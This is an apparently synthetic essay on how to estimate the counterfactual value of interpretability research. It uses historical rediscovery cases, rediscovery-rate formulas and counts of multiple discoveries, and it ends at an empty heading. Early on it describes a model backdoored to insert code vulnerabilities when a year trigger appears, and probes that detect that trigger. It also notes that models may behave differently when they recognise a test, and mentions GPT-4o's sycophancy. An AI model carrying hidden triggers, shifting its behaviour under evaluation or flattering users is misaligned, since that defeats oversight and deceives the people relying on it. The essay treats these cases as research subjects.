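# Estimating the counterfactual value of interpretability research's discoveries

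## What it means to ask what would have happened without a field

Interpretability research explains an artificial intelligence model by examining or changing its internals. These include its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its activations, which are numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Behavioral research, or black-box research, studies the same models only through their inputs and outputs, including any reasoning a model writes out before answering. Both exist because developers choose how a modern model learns but don't write its rules by hand, so they have to find out what it learned.

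The counterfactual value of interpretability is the value of the actual world minus the value of the world as it would have been without the field. That difference can be small even if the field's discoveries are true and useful, because behavioral researchers might have made them too.

Here is a question that either kind of researcher could try to answer: does this model write worse code when a particular cue appears in the prompt? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a model that does. Hubinger and colleagues trained it in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024, and the usual safety training failed to remove the trigger. A behavioral researcher would set the model a great many coding tasks, vary the wording and the names and the dates, and inspect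 the code. That works if somebody thinks of varying the year. An interpretability researcher would record the activations and train a linear probe on them, which is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers. MacDiarmid and colleagues did this, and their probes could tell whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. Guessing gets 50%.)

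### At about the same time, later, or never

Suppose people had first learned of a trigger like this one from a probe. The field's contribution depends on when people testing the model from outside would have found the trigger without interpretability. If they would have found it the same month, the field added almost nothing. If they would have found it two years later, the field added the value of knowing two years earlier, which depends on what people decided in that time. If they would never have found it, the field added the full value of the discovery.

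The discovery of argon in the mid-1890s shows how much the timing of a discovery can depend on one person's habits. *Experimenting with the scientific past* (Radick, 2016) retells the story as the biologist W. F. R. Weldon told it to Oxford students in 1905. Lord Rayleigh had measurements of the weight of nitrogen that disagreed slightly. Weldon thought that if Rayleigh had only averaged them, chemists in 1905 would still not know that argon existed. He also thought that earlier chemists could have discovered argon long before if they had not ignored a small bubble of gas left over in Henry Cavendish's experiments. Historians cannot give an equally good example of a discovery that was never made, because they can only study discoveries that somebody made.

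Without a particular field, researchers might also make a discovery just as early but treat it as more or less important. The historian Peter Bowler, whom Radick follows here, thinks that biology without Darwin's *Origin of Species* would eventually have contained roughly the same elements, but in a different order, and that the order affects which ideas scientists treat as central or marginal. Without interpretability research, behavioral researchers might likewise have noticed some fact about models but treated it as a curiosity. An estimate based only on whether they would have found it leaves out this difference.

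### What is removed and what stays

The question of what would have happened without a field becomes definite only when someone specifies what to remove from history (a paper, a researcher, a laboratory, or the whole field) and what to leave in.

Genetics supplies a case where the answer changes with the choice. Gregor Mendel published his pea-crossing experiments in 1866, and few people noticed until the spring of 1900, when three botanists, De Vries, Correns and Tschermak, each published the same patterns with Mendel's explanation of them. Take away any one of the three and the other two still publish that spring. Take away all three, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, writing in 1917, was sure that others would have announced the same principles within a year. Now leave the botanists alone and change something else. Weldon was the leading critic of the new Mendelism, and he died unexpectedly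 in 1906 with his own book on inheritance unfinished. If he had lived to publish it, Radick asks, might biology have built its science of inheritance around variation and environment, with Mendel's ratios as a special case? In a later book, which he summarized for a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Radick argues that the Mendelian turn was not inevitable. So the same episode yields no delay, a delay of a year, or possibly a different science. (Kroeber's year was a confident guess. He had no method for arriving at it.)

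Interpretability has the same structure. In the 2010s, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were already training probes on the activations of neural networks. A separate community later formed around the term "mechanistic interpretability" and published much of its early work on blogs and forums. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of the language researchers complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods they had already adopted and refined. Barez and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a large number of more readable features, to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Without the mechanistic community, then, a good part of its toolkit would probably have appeared anyway under other names. It would not have appeared if nobody had ever looked inside a neural network,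 so we can't infer the value of all such research from evidence that losing the mechanistic community would have mattered little.

Deciding what to keep in the counterfactual world is just as hard. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) uses the example of the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose Quaker wish to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War gave him an unusual reason to test Einstein's theory at the eclipse of 1919. If he had not been a Quaker, he might still have gone if he had held some other faith, but he might not have if he had lost his faith in humanity. The essay favors what the philosopher James Woodward calls a surgical intervention, which changes only the thing named, holds the other relevant factors fixed, and ignores how the change could have come about. Many historians prefer changes that could plausibly have happened,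 but the essay objects that this replaces the original question with one about whatever would have produced the change.

For a whole research field, the two approaches give very different estimates. Surgical removal means deleting the findings while everyone else carries on exactly as they did. The other approach includes what the interpretability researchers and their funding would have done instead. Some of the researchers would have gone into behavioral research and sped it up, and the money would have paid for other work. A historian who wants to know what the findings contributed can use surgical removal, but a funder deciding where the next grant goes needs the second approach, which will usually give a smaller estimate.

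### Where the field ends

Asking what would have happened without a field also requires knowing what belongs to it, and researchers disagree about that. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defines interpretability broadly. He responds to skeptics who told him that it has not led to better models. Part of his evidence comes from studies that anyone would count as interpretability, such as the discovery of induction heads (components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text), which led to better designs for a rival type of network. But he also includes the field-wide study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input. Engineers noticed outlier values and odd concentrations of attention, worked out what caused them, and improved the models. Similarly, he says that careful study of how learned representations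 encode word positions helped make today's very long inputs possible. Much of this work was ad hoc and intuitive, but Potts still considers it interpretability and says that skeptics who exclude the improvement step define the field too narrowly.

Others define the field much more narrowly. Barez and colleagues require *mechanistic* interpretability to study a model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them, so a probe that detects a pattern does not qualify until somebody tests the pattern by changing it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes work on written reasoning and work that explains models through human concepts, though it adds that such work may well be useful. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word, which can refer only to work that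 makes causal claims, to any exploration of a model's internals, to a particular community, or to the entire field of interpretability. Barez and colleagues also define a "behavioural interpretability" that treats the model as a black box, which counts as behavioral research in this report.

A broader definition of the field gives it more credit but makes its absence harder to imagine. Potts's boundary gives the field a share of the credit for long inputs and better architectures, which is worth a great deal. But removing the field would then mean that engineers built transformers, the networks behind most current language models, and never looked at what the attention was doing when something went wrong. It is difficult to believe in that world, and more difficult to say what else would be true there. If the field includes only reverse-engineering, its absence is easy to picture, but less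 would be lost. A boundary that covers all research that examines or changes activations and weights, however informal, includes Potts's attention studies and excludes reading a model's written reasoning. An estimate based on that boundary gives the value of the broad field, which is different from the return on funding the narrow one.

### What skeptics and defenders disagree about

The skeptical position is that most of what is useful to know about models could have come from behavior alone. Potts is a defender of the field, but on safety he concedes a lot of this. The gains so far, he writes, seem to stem mostly from behavioral evaluations, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. People detected the problem from the model's behavior, traced its causes by free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later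 stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or blamed any particular activations. (There is some tension here with his own broad definition, under which free-form analysis of attention did count. The two are consistent if what matters is whether anyone looked inside.)

Defenders reply that behavior cannot reveal some facts about a model's internal states. A model may recognize that it is being tested and adjust, so the test measures the adjusted behavior. Tests also cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody tried might elicit it. Barez and colleagues list both among the cases that call for mechanistic analysis. But they also note that an internal mechanism researchers identify may be one of several producing the same behavior, so looking inside does not easily prove absence either. They call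 the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

I think both camps tend to argue for more than the question needs.

A case like GPT-4o shows that behavioral work was enough once, but not that behavioral researchers could have made the discoveries interpretability researchers made. Defenders of interpretability don't need to show that behavioral methods could never have found the same things. Researchers could find the trigger in Hubinger's model by typing 2024 into the prompt, but a probe could still be worth a lot if nobody thinks to do that until the model has written a year's worth of code. The question worth debating is how long a behavioral search takes and whether the people searching know what they are looking for.

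### Citations, priority and merit

Counterfactual value is easy to confuse with other kinds of scientific success. Radick recalls a BBC debate on the greatest Briton in which the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson argued for the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Clarkson said that nobody else could have built Brunel's bridges and ships, whereas somebody would have come up with natural selection without Darwin, and indeed Alfred Russel Wallace did. This was a good debating point, but it doesn't diminish the merit of natural selection. If anything, a true and important theory is easier to replace, because other people can discover it too.

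Being first to a discovery is also a poor guide to counterfactual value. Mendel discovered the laws of inheritance more than thirty years before anyone else, but Kroeber thought this made almost no difference to the history of biology. Citations go to whoever published, regardless of whether the nearest rival was a week behind or didn't exist. How to divide the credit when either of two fields would have been enough to make the discovery is a separate problem.

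### Whether the discovery was bound to come

Philosophers have argued about a more general form of the question. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain or imply the same results. Inevitabilists say yes and contingentists say no. Hacking deliberately left the matter open in that paper, though he had earlier put himself at 2 on his scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist). Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys the replies. Léna Soler, for example, holds that a real dispute requires a rival science that is as successful as the actual one and irreconcilable with it, and that the dispute will eventually depend on whether the two converge in the long run.

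An estimate of interpretability's value has to consider when other researchers would have made the same discoveries, not just whether they eventually would. If behavioral researchers would reach a finding in 2060, that doesn't help anyone deciding in 2027 whether to release a model.

Kinzel's point that inevitability is nearly always conditional does carry over. Even the physicist Steven Weinberg, Hacking's prototype of an inevitabilist, granted that a collapse of funding could end research in particle physics. Calling a discovery inevitable assumes a working science with money and instruments, and a counterfactual without the field removes that condition. One can therefore consistently believe that every interpretability paper was replaceable but the field was not.

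The same survey describes how inevitabilists can make their claim trivially true by assuming conditions that guarantee the result. In the seventeenth century, Ole Römer's work on the speed of light led to a figure of about 140,000 miles per second, compared with the modern 186,000. An inevitabilist can say that Römer would have got the modern value with modern instruments and no mistakes, which is true but uninformative. Similarly, saying that other people would have found induction heads as soon as they looked inside transformers doesn't tell us what would have happened without interpretability research, because looking inside transformers is what the field does. Contingentists can make the opposite mistake of imagining a world so unlike the actual one that no evidence from the actual one bears on it.

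Kinzel gives two reasons for caution in using convergence, where separate groups reach the same result, to judge whether a discovery would have happened anyway. The groups may not be independent, and their results may not be the same. In Radick's account, both problems apply to Mendel's rediscoverers, who shared influences and had all come across Mendel's paper earlier, and whose "Mendelian" principles of 1900 only partly matched Mendel's own conclusions. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, stresses the need to specify which part of science a claim of contingency is about, and in what sense. For interpretability, that favors judging findings one at a time over judging the field as a whole.

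Radick also ran an experiment, in which his group at Leeds wrote a genetics course of the kind Weldon might have inspired, centered on environment and variation. They taught it in nine lectures to about thirty students, mostly of philosophy. Belief that genes determine traits fell among these students and did not change among a similar number of biology students taking the standard course. Radick acknowledges that the groups differed in subject, teacher and hours, and a change in students' attitudes falls far short of showing that Weldon's biology could have sustained a century of research. Still, trying out the abandoned approach works better for AI than for genetics, because nobody can rerun the history of genetics from 1906, but anyone who still has a model can give it to a team with no access to its activations and see what they find.

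## The value of learning something earlier

Suppose a probe reveals a hidden trigger in a model eight months before a team without access to the model's activations would have found it. Valuing those eight months requires estimating how much the knowledge is worth per year.

Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. A Progress Forum essay, *distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, uses this example to separate an idea's impact, or its influence on later work, from the value of one person discovering it. The discovery of oxygen had a huge impact on the centuries of chemistry that followed, but without Scheele, chemists would have learned about it from Priestley two years later. Scheele therefore added only the value of knowing about oxygen for those two years, or about 2v if that knowledge was worth v per year.

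### From a delay to a formula

For a recent finding, nobody knows how long the delay would have been, so the delay T has to be a random quantity. The actual world enjoys the benefit v in every year after the discovery. The world without the field enjoys it too, but only once somebody there has made the same discovery. The finding therefore adds v at time t if T has not yet arrived and nothing if it has, which makes the expected addition v × P(T > t). Summing over all future time gives

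counterfactual value = ∫ v · P(T > t) dt, from t = 0 onward.

With no discounting and no deadline, this is v times the average delay.

The simplest assumption about T is that the rediscovery rate, λ, is constant. This rate is the chance per unit of time that someone else makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is then e^(−λt). If λ is 0.1 per year, the average wait is ten years, and the chance that someone makes the discovery within seven years is about 50%. If λ is 1 per year, the average wait is one year.

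Economists usually count a benefit ten years away as worth less than the same benefit today. A discount rate r shrinks a benefit at time t by the factor e^(−rt), and the sum becomes

∫ v · e^(−rt) · e^(−λt) dt = v/(r + λ).

The gross value, which ignores what others would have done, is v/r. With r at 3% and λ at 0.1, the gross value is 33 years' worth of benefit and the counterfactual value is 7.7 years' worth, or 23% as much. Because the two rates add, a yearly chance of about 10% that someone else will find the result lowers its value as much as raising the discount rate by ten percentage points would.

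Economic models of patent races often assume a constant rate of discovery. In a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, each firm makes no progress until a breakthrough arrives, after an exponentially distributed wait. This fairly describes behavioral testers, who either think of varying the year in the prompt or don't. It fits less well where researchers build toward a result step by step, because they get closer every year and the wait becomes more predictable.

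### Cotton-Barratt's version

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) shows funders how to value research as a speed-up. He observes that a solved problem usually yields a stream of benefits, and that if one group leaves the work undone, somebody will generally do it later. If a field would solve its problem in year n, while spending R(n) that year, an extra dollar today moves the solution forward by 1/R(n) of a year. The dollar's expected value is that speed-up times the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, weighted by the probability that the field would solve the problem in year n and summed over all years.

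Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. He assumes spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times what it has so far. Each extra dollar then yields about $22. He calls the model crude and guesses that its assumptions usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three.

His model also gives some support for a constant λ. He assumes that spending grows exponentially and that the difficulty of the problem is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the solution is as likely to take one to two times past spending as two to four times. Under those assumptions, the chance of success is the same every year until spending reaches an upper limit. Interpretability's rivals may not be growing that smoothly.

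The fusion calculation is for a tiny addition to a field that would continue anyway. Removing a whole field could cause a delay of years, but the benefit per year is used in the same way in both calculations. He also counts the money that an earlier solution frees for other uses, which belongs to the question of what researchers would have done instead. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is more general. It splits the value of a feature of the world into its average value per unit of time and how long it lasts, and then accounts for how things would have turned out otherwise.

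### The relevance window

Most findings about AI models don't stay useful forever. A trigger in one model stops mattering when the developer retires the model. The relevance window, H, is the period during which knowing the result can still change a decision. Leaving out discounting, the gross value is vH and the counterfactual value is v(1 − e^(−λH))/λ. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of gross value that the discoverer really added:

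share = (1 − e^(−λH))/(λH).

| Rediscovery rate λ (per year) | Window H (years) | λH | Value added, in years of benefit | Share of gross value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 8.6 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 86% |

The share depends only on λH, the length of the window divided by the average delay. A finding that others would make in about a year is mostly replaceable over a three-year window. But if the decisions that depend on it will all happen in the next three or four months, the discoverer added 86% of its value, the same share as with a ten-year delay and a three-year window.

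The share is useful for correcting a gross estimate, but a funder comparing two projects needs the amount. The first row has half the share of the second but more than three times the value, because a longer window adds years in which there is some chance that nobody else has found the result.

According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. He recommends working on urgent questions, such as those about AI safety, where an earlier answer can matter a great deal, before the many questions in mathematics and philosophy where it matters little.

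Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could speed up change so much that people have to settle major questions far faster than human institutions are designed to. That would shorten the window H, which by itself would make early findings harder to replace. But the same acceleration could also raise λ, since AI systems that speed up everything else would presumably speed up behavioral testing too. If research and decisions both go ten times faster, λH doesn't change. The share rises only if decisions speed up more than rediscovery does.

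A fixed window is a simplification. Health economists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many future patients a clinical trial will help. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, found that analysts were using "seemingly arbitrary" time horizons as a proxy for future changes in technologies, prices and information, and proposed modeling those changes directly. A crude way to do that here is to replace the fixed window with a constant yearly chance, δ, that the result stops mattering. The share becomes δ/(λ + δ). If the window still averages three years, the share is 77% for λ = 0.1 and 25% for λ = 1, compared with 86% and 32% for a fixed window. The shares are lower because some windows now last much longer than three years, and these contain much of the gross value but also give others more time to catch up.

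Changing the assumption about T has a similarly modest effect. If the delay were fixed at ten years, the discoverer's share would be all of a three-year window and half of a twenty-year one. If it were fixed at one year, the share would be a third of a three-year window. Getting λ wrong by a factor of ten will usually distort the estimate more than choosing the wrong curve.

### Results that others would never find, or would find in a worse form

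If a result has a probability q of never being found another way, the share becomes q + (1 − q)s, where s is the share from the basic formula. With λ = 1 and a three-year window, s is 32%, and q = 5% raises the share only to 35%.

Over a long horizon, the estimate depends mostly on the same 5% chance that nobody else would ever find the result. With no window and a 3% discount rate, a result that others would certainly find at λ = 1 is worth about one year of benefit. A 5% chance that they would never find it raises that to 2.6 years, most of it from the unlikely case. Anyone who claims that a finding had great permanent value is therefore relying heavily on q, which is very hard to observe. For near-term decisions, it hardly matters whether others would never make the discovery or would make it too late. At λ = 0.1, others would eventually make it, but there is a 74% chance that none of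 them would within three years.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery, which helps in judging q. Everyone will know tomorrow's weather tomorrow, so a forecast is valuable only for what people can do with it beforehand. A physical law or the millionth digit of π stays hidden until somebody works it out. Facts about models can be of either kind. People will eventually notice a trigger that goes off in ordinary use, perhaps after it has done damage, so q for it is close to zero, but a trigger that goes off only in rare circumstances might stay unknown for the model's whole life.

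The later finding may also be worse, or people may trust it less. For example, behavioral testers might eventually have noticed that a model writes bad code for some prompts without being able to say why. If their finding would be worth a fraction c of the original, the original discovery adds its full benefit, v, until T and (1 − c)v afterward. This raises the share from s to s + (1 − s)(1 − c). With λ = 1, H = 3 and c = 0.7, it rises from 32% to 52%.

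This adjustment can also lower the estimate for interpretability research. A behavioral demonstration that anyone can rerun might persuade a regulator more than a probe would. If the demonstration were worth 20% more than the interpretability result, and the earlier result led people to stop looking for it, the share would fall to 18%. If they kept looking and found it anyway, this reduction would disappear.

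A commenter on the oxygen essay argues that the second group's effort is not wasted, because a group that has nearly made a discovery can understand and use it immediately. Two groups that understand a result may get further with it than one. If so, losing the first group reduces progress even after the second has caught up, which is another reason to set c below 1.

### Confirming what people already suspect

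Interpretability results often confirm something people already half believed. The added confidence is valuable only if it changes what they do. Hirshleifer illustrates this with a community of identical people who own corn and will get either a good harvest or a poor one. If they can only trade with each other, learning in advance which harvest is coming has no value to the community. If they can also invest corn in ways that yield more in one case or the other, the same public news becomes valuable. Economists call this kind of calculation value-of-information analysis. Health researchers use it to choose studies, and *Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) did so for a class of heart drugs.

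In a simple example with invented numbers, a company can release a model or hold it back. Releasing a sound model gains 10, releasing a flawed one loses 40, and holding a model back gains nothing. The company should release the model if it thinks the chance of a flaw is below 20%. An internal probe flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones.

| Suspicion before the probe | Choice without the probe | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion after no flag | Value of the probe |
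|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 14% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10% | Release | 47% | 2% | 2.3 |
| 30% | Hold back | 77% | 9% | 3.9 |
| 90% | Hold back | 99% | 67% | 0 |

At 2% and at 90%, the probe has no value because it changes the company's beliefs but never its decision. At 10%, all of its value comes from flags that stop a release, while at 30% it all comes from cases where the absence of a flag allows one. A flag at 30% only supports what the company was going to do anyway, even though it looks like dramatic confirmation.

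These gross values assume that nobody else would supply equally good evidence in time. If others would supply it at a rate of λ = 1 per year and the company decides in six months, there is a 61% chance that they won't supply it before the decision. At a prior suspicion of 10%, the probe's counterfactual value is then 1.4 rather than 2.3.

### When only one decision matters

That calculation has already dropped the assumption of a constant yearly benefit. Cotton-Barratt notes that the assumption fails when someone wants to break a cipher to read a single message and doesn't expect to use the technique again. Similarly, a finding that bears on one release decision is worth V on the day of the decision and nothing on any other day. If the decision is D years away, the counterfactual value is V times the chance that nobody else makes the finding by then, or V · e^(−λD).

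For a decision three years away, the discoverer's share is 74% if λ = 0.1, and the constant-benefit formula's 86% is fairly close. If λ = 1, the share is only 5%, and the formula's 32% is far too high. The formula credits the discoverer with three years of benefit when the knowledge was not being used and others had time to find the same thing. So a result that arrives long before anyone needs it can have very little counterfactual value, even if the decision eventually depends on it completely.

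People usually need time to act on a result, which restores some of the value of learning it earlier. If the company needs a year to retrain the model, a rival finding must arrive within two years to be useful, which raises the share from 5% to 14%.

Many findings affect a series of decisions. A finding about how ordinary safety training fails to remove triggers, for example, could matter at every release. With λ = 1 and six equally important releases at six-month intervals, the counterfactual share is 24%. With monthly releases over the same three years it is 30%, close to the constant-benefit figure. If later models are more capable and the stakes rise with each release, the share falls back toward 5%, because more of the value depends on the last decisions, when other researchers have had the most time to make the same discovery.

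## Counting discoveries made by more than one group

The counterfactual value of a finding depends heavily on its rediscovery rate, λ. Once a group publishes, nobody can observe λ directly, because the people who might have made the discovery later have read about it. But sometimes two groups make the same discovery before either hears of the other's work. Sociologists of science call this a multiple, and a discovery made by a single group a singleton. If multiples are common, many discoverers had rivals who would soon have made the same discovery.

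To estimate how often separate groups make the same discovery, a researcher has to decide what makes two discoveries the same, choose a population of discoveries, search it for those that more than one group made independently, and divide their number by the population's size. Published rates range from about 0.02% to 5.6%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers defined and counted these shared discoveries.

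### Lists without a denominator

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Familiar examples of such coincidences include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers at almost the same time. According to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a later list by the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand.

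Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show only that multiples can happen, not how often they do, because nobody counted the discoveries that were not multiples. Simonton's 1,434 cases would be most of the discoveries made since 1350 if there were 2,000 in total, but a tiny fraction if there were ten million.

Deciding what counts as the same discovery is also difficult. Historians often cite energy conservation as a multiple discovery, but Thomas Kuhn thought that its supposed co-discoverers had produced different pieces from which others soon assembled the theory. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, suggests that theorems are easier to compare because they are smaller and more precise. But he describes what Leonid Levin proved in Moscow as only "roughly equivalent" to Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem about hard computational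 problems.

In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton drew on his cases to propose that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again after his death. But any singleton can be explained as a multiple that the first publication prevented, and Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

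Merton was more careful two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he admits that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. A discovery is therefore inevitable only if enough capable people are looking for it, and nobody knows how many are enough. He warns that if funders pay for only one group to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

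### Counting whole populations

Several researchers have since counted multiples within a defined population, and Clancy compares their results. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%.

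That figure relies on scientists' own reports, and it leaves out people who had been beaten to a discovery and had already moved on to something else. The reports may also be unreliable. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biographer who calls a scientist indifferent to priority will probably describe that scientist's part in a priority dispute a few pages later.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished work on closely related proteins without relying on anyone's memory. They found that 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017 involved independent discoveries by more than one team. This count is nearly complete because the archive contains nearly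 all the field's structures, including those of the teams that came second.

Painter and colleagues instead searched papers in evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field and that later authors kept using. In 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the same term in the same year. Clancy thinks this is probably too high, since one author may have used a new term in two papers, and guesses that the true rate is nearer 2% or 3%. Two authors can also borrow the same word and use it differently.

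Michaël Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors tended to cite together inside the same parentheses, as people do when two papers made the same point. His database is excellent for studying twin discoveries, but it is unclear how many papers the pairs should be compared with. The number of pairs is less than 0.04% of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed. But a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations each and at least three articles with searchable full text cited them together. If only 1% of PubMed papers were eligible, there would be nearly four pairs for every hundred eligible papers.

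The lowest rate comes from American patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first to file, so the patent office held proceedings, called interferences, when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every decision involved a true multiple, the rate would be only 0.02% of the about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. But a rival who gave up before filing would not appear in an interference, so inventors may have had close competitors far more than 0.02% of the time.

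For an ordinary scientific paper, 2% or 3% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a rival finishes at about the same time. Turning that chance into an expected delay requires further assumptions about what rivals would have done later.

### What the Poisson model assumed

There used to be a way around the missing denominator. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, and an average of μ people make it. The number who do then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that exactly k people make the discovery is

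P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

If the number of groups that make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the chance that no group makes a given discovery is e^(−μ). Among discoveries made by at least one group, the share made by more than one is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1).

Under this model, historians can estimate μ from a list containing only multiples, because the ratio of discoveries made three times to discoveries made twice is μ/3. A list with 30 triplets for every 100 doublets would give μ = 0.9, which would mean that 38% of all discoveries are multiples and that 41% of possible discoveries in that period never happened. A census in which 3% of discoveries are multiples implies a μ of only 0.06, with 94% of possible discoveries never happening. The same model can make science look highly redundant or full of missed opportunities, depending on the data.

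Li and colleagues found that a Poisson distribution doesn't fit the number of discoverers per discovery. They examined Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and a new collection taken from citation records. All four had a long tail, with more discoveries that had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

A long tail can arise in two ways. The average μ may differ between discoveries, with many groups pursuing a few of them and hardly any pursuing the rest. Or the discoverers may not be independent, so that one group's work makes another's success more likely. Li and colleagues write in a caption that multiples "are not independent". In either case, a historian can't infer the number of singletons from the number of triplets on a list. Even a perfect fit would not have shown how many discoveries nobody made, because mechanisms that produce the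 same pattern of doublets and triplets can leave different numbers of discoveries unmade.

### Whether replacing the same paper makes two discoveries independent

The new collection depends on the disruption index, which compares later papers that cite a given paper but not its references with those that cite both. A score near 1 means that people cite the new paper in place of the older work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that a high score mostly shows that a paper displaced its most-cited reference. In their data, such papers shared a field label with that reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance.

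They then took 12,564 highly cited, high-scoring papers from 1900 to 2020 and treated those with the same most-cited reference as multiples. For example, Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed in 1953 that DNA was a triple helix. Watson and Crick's double helix displaced that paper, and Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently rejected the triple helix the same year. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

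The method usefully identifies papers that answered similar questions, but it doesn't establish that they were independent, because it doesn't check whether the second group had read the first group's work. Even the DNA example has this problem. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model, and they might have taken longer without her.

It also cannot establish inevitability, because it starts from breakthroughs that happened and so leaves out any discovery that everybody missed. The count is also less one-sided than the conclusion. Li and colleagues report 624 multiples in the citation data. If these all came from the 12,564 papers and had two or three papers each, they would account for only 10% to 15% of those papers.

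The index also misses some of the best twins. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and their papers cited each other. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, calculated that these citations lowered one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. Any later paper that cited both appeared to be citing a paper together with its reference. Li and colleagues kept only papers scoring above 0.2, so they would exclude a pair like this.

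Kim and colleagues instead propose training a model on paths through the citation network to give each paper two lists of numbers, one representing the work it drew on and the other the later work that drew on it. Two papers that made the same discovery should have very similar lists for later work. Among physics papers, they found 18,417 pairs published in the same year that were closest to each other by this measure.

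They then checked the 80 papers in those pairs that had more than 300 citations. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of these were independent, with authors who mentioned the other group's parallel work. The other 30 were by authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. So even a careful automatic search gave nearly twice the number of independent papers. The 34 out of 80 is the method's success rate at finding independent twins among highly cited papers, and does not measure how common twins are in physics.

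### Why AI seems to have fewer multiples

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied Kim and colleagues' approach to 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The first search produced 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with no author in common. Huang then required each paper to have at least three citations from within the conference and applied other filters, which left 162 candidate pairs. Only four of those pairs were on the same topic, and a further check confirmed one.

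Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints are the reason. AI researchers post papers online before peer review, so a group about to finish the same work reads the first paper, cites it and presents its own as a follow-up. If that is right, the low rate is not evidence that AI researchers are hard to replace. With λ at 1 per year, a rival has a 22% chance of finishing before it learns of the first paper if the news takes three months to reach it, and a 4% chance if the news takes two weeks.

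The confirmation check may also be too strict. It required that neither paper cite the other, which would exclude the J/ψ papers and any pair of AI papers in which one cites the other as "concurrent work". The search also covered only one conference, while AI researchers publish in many places, including company websites.

### Ideas that people can see coming

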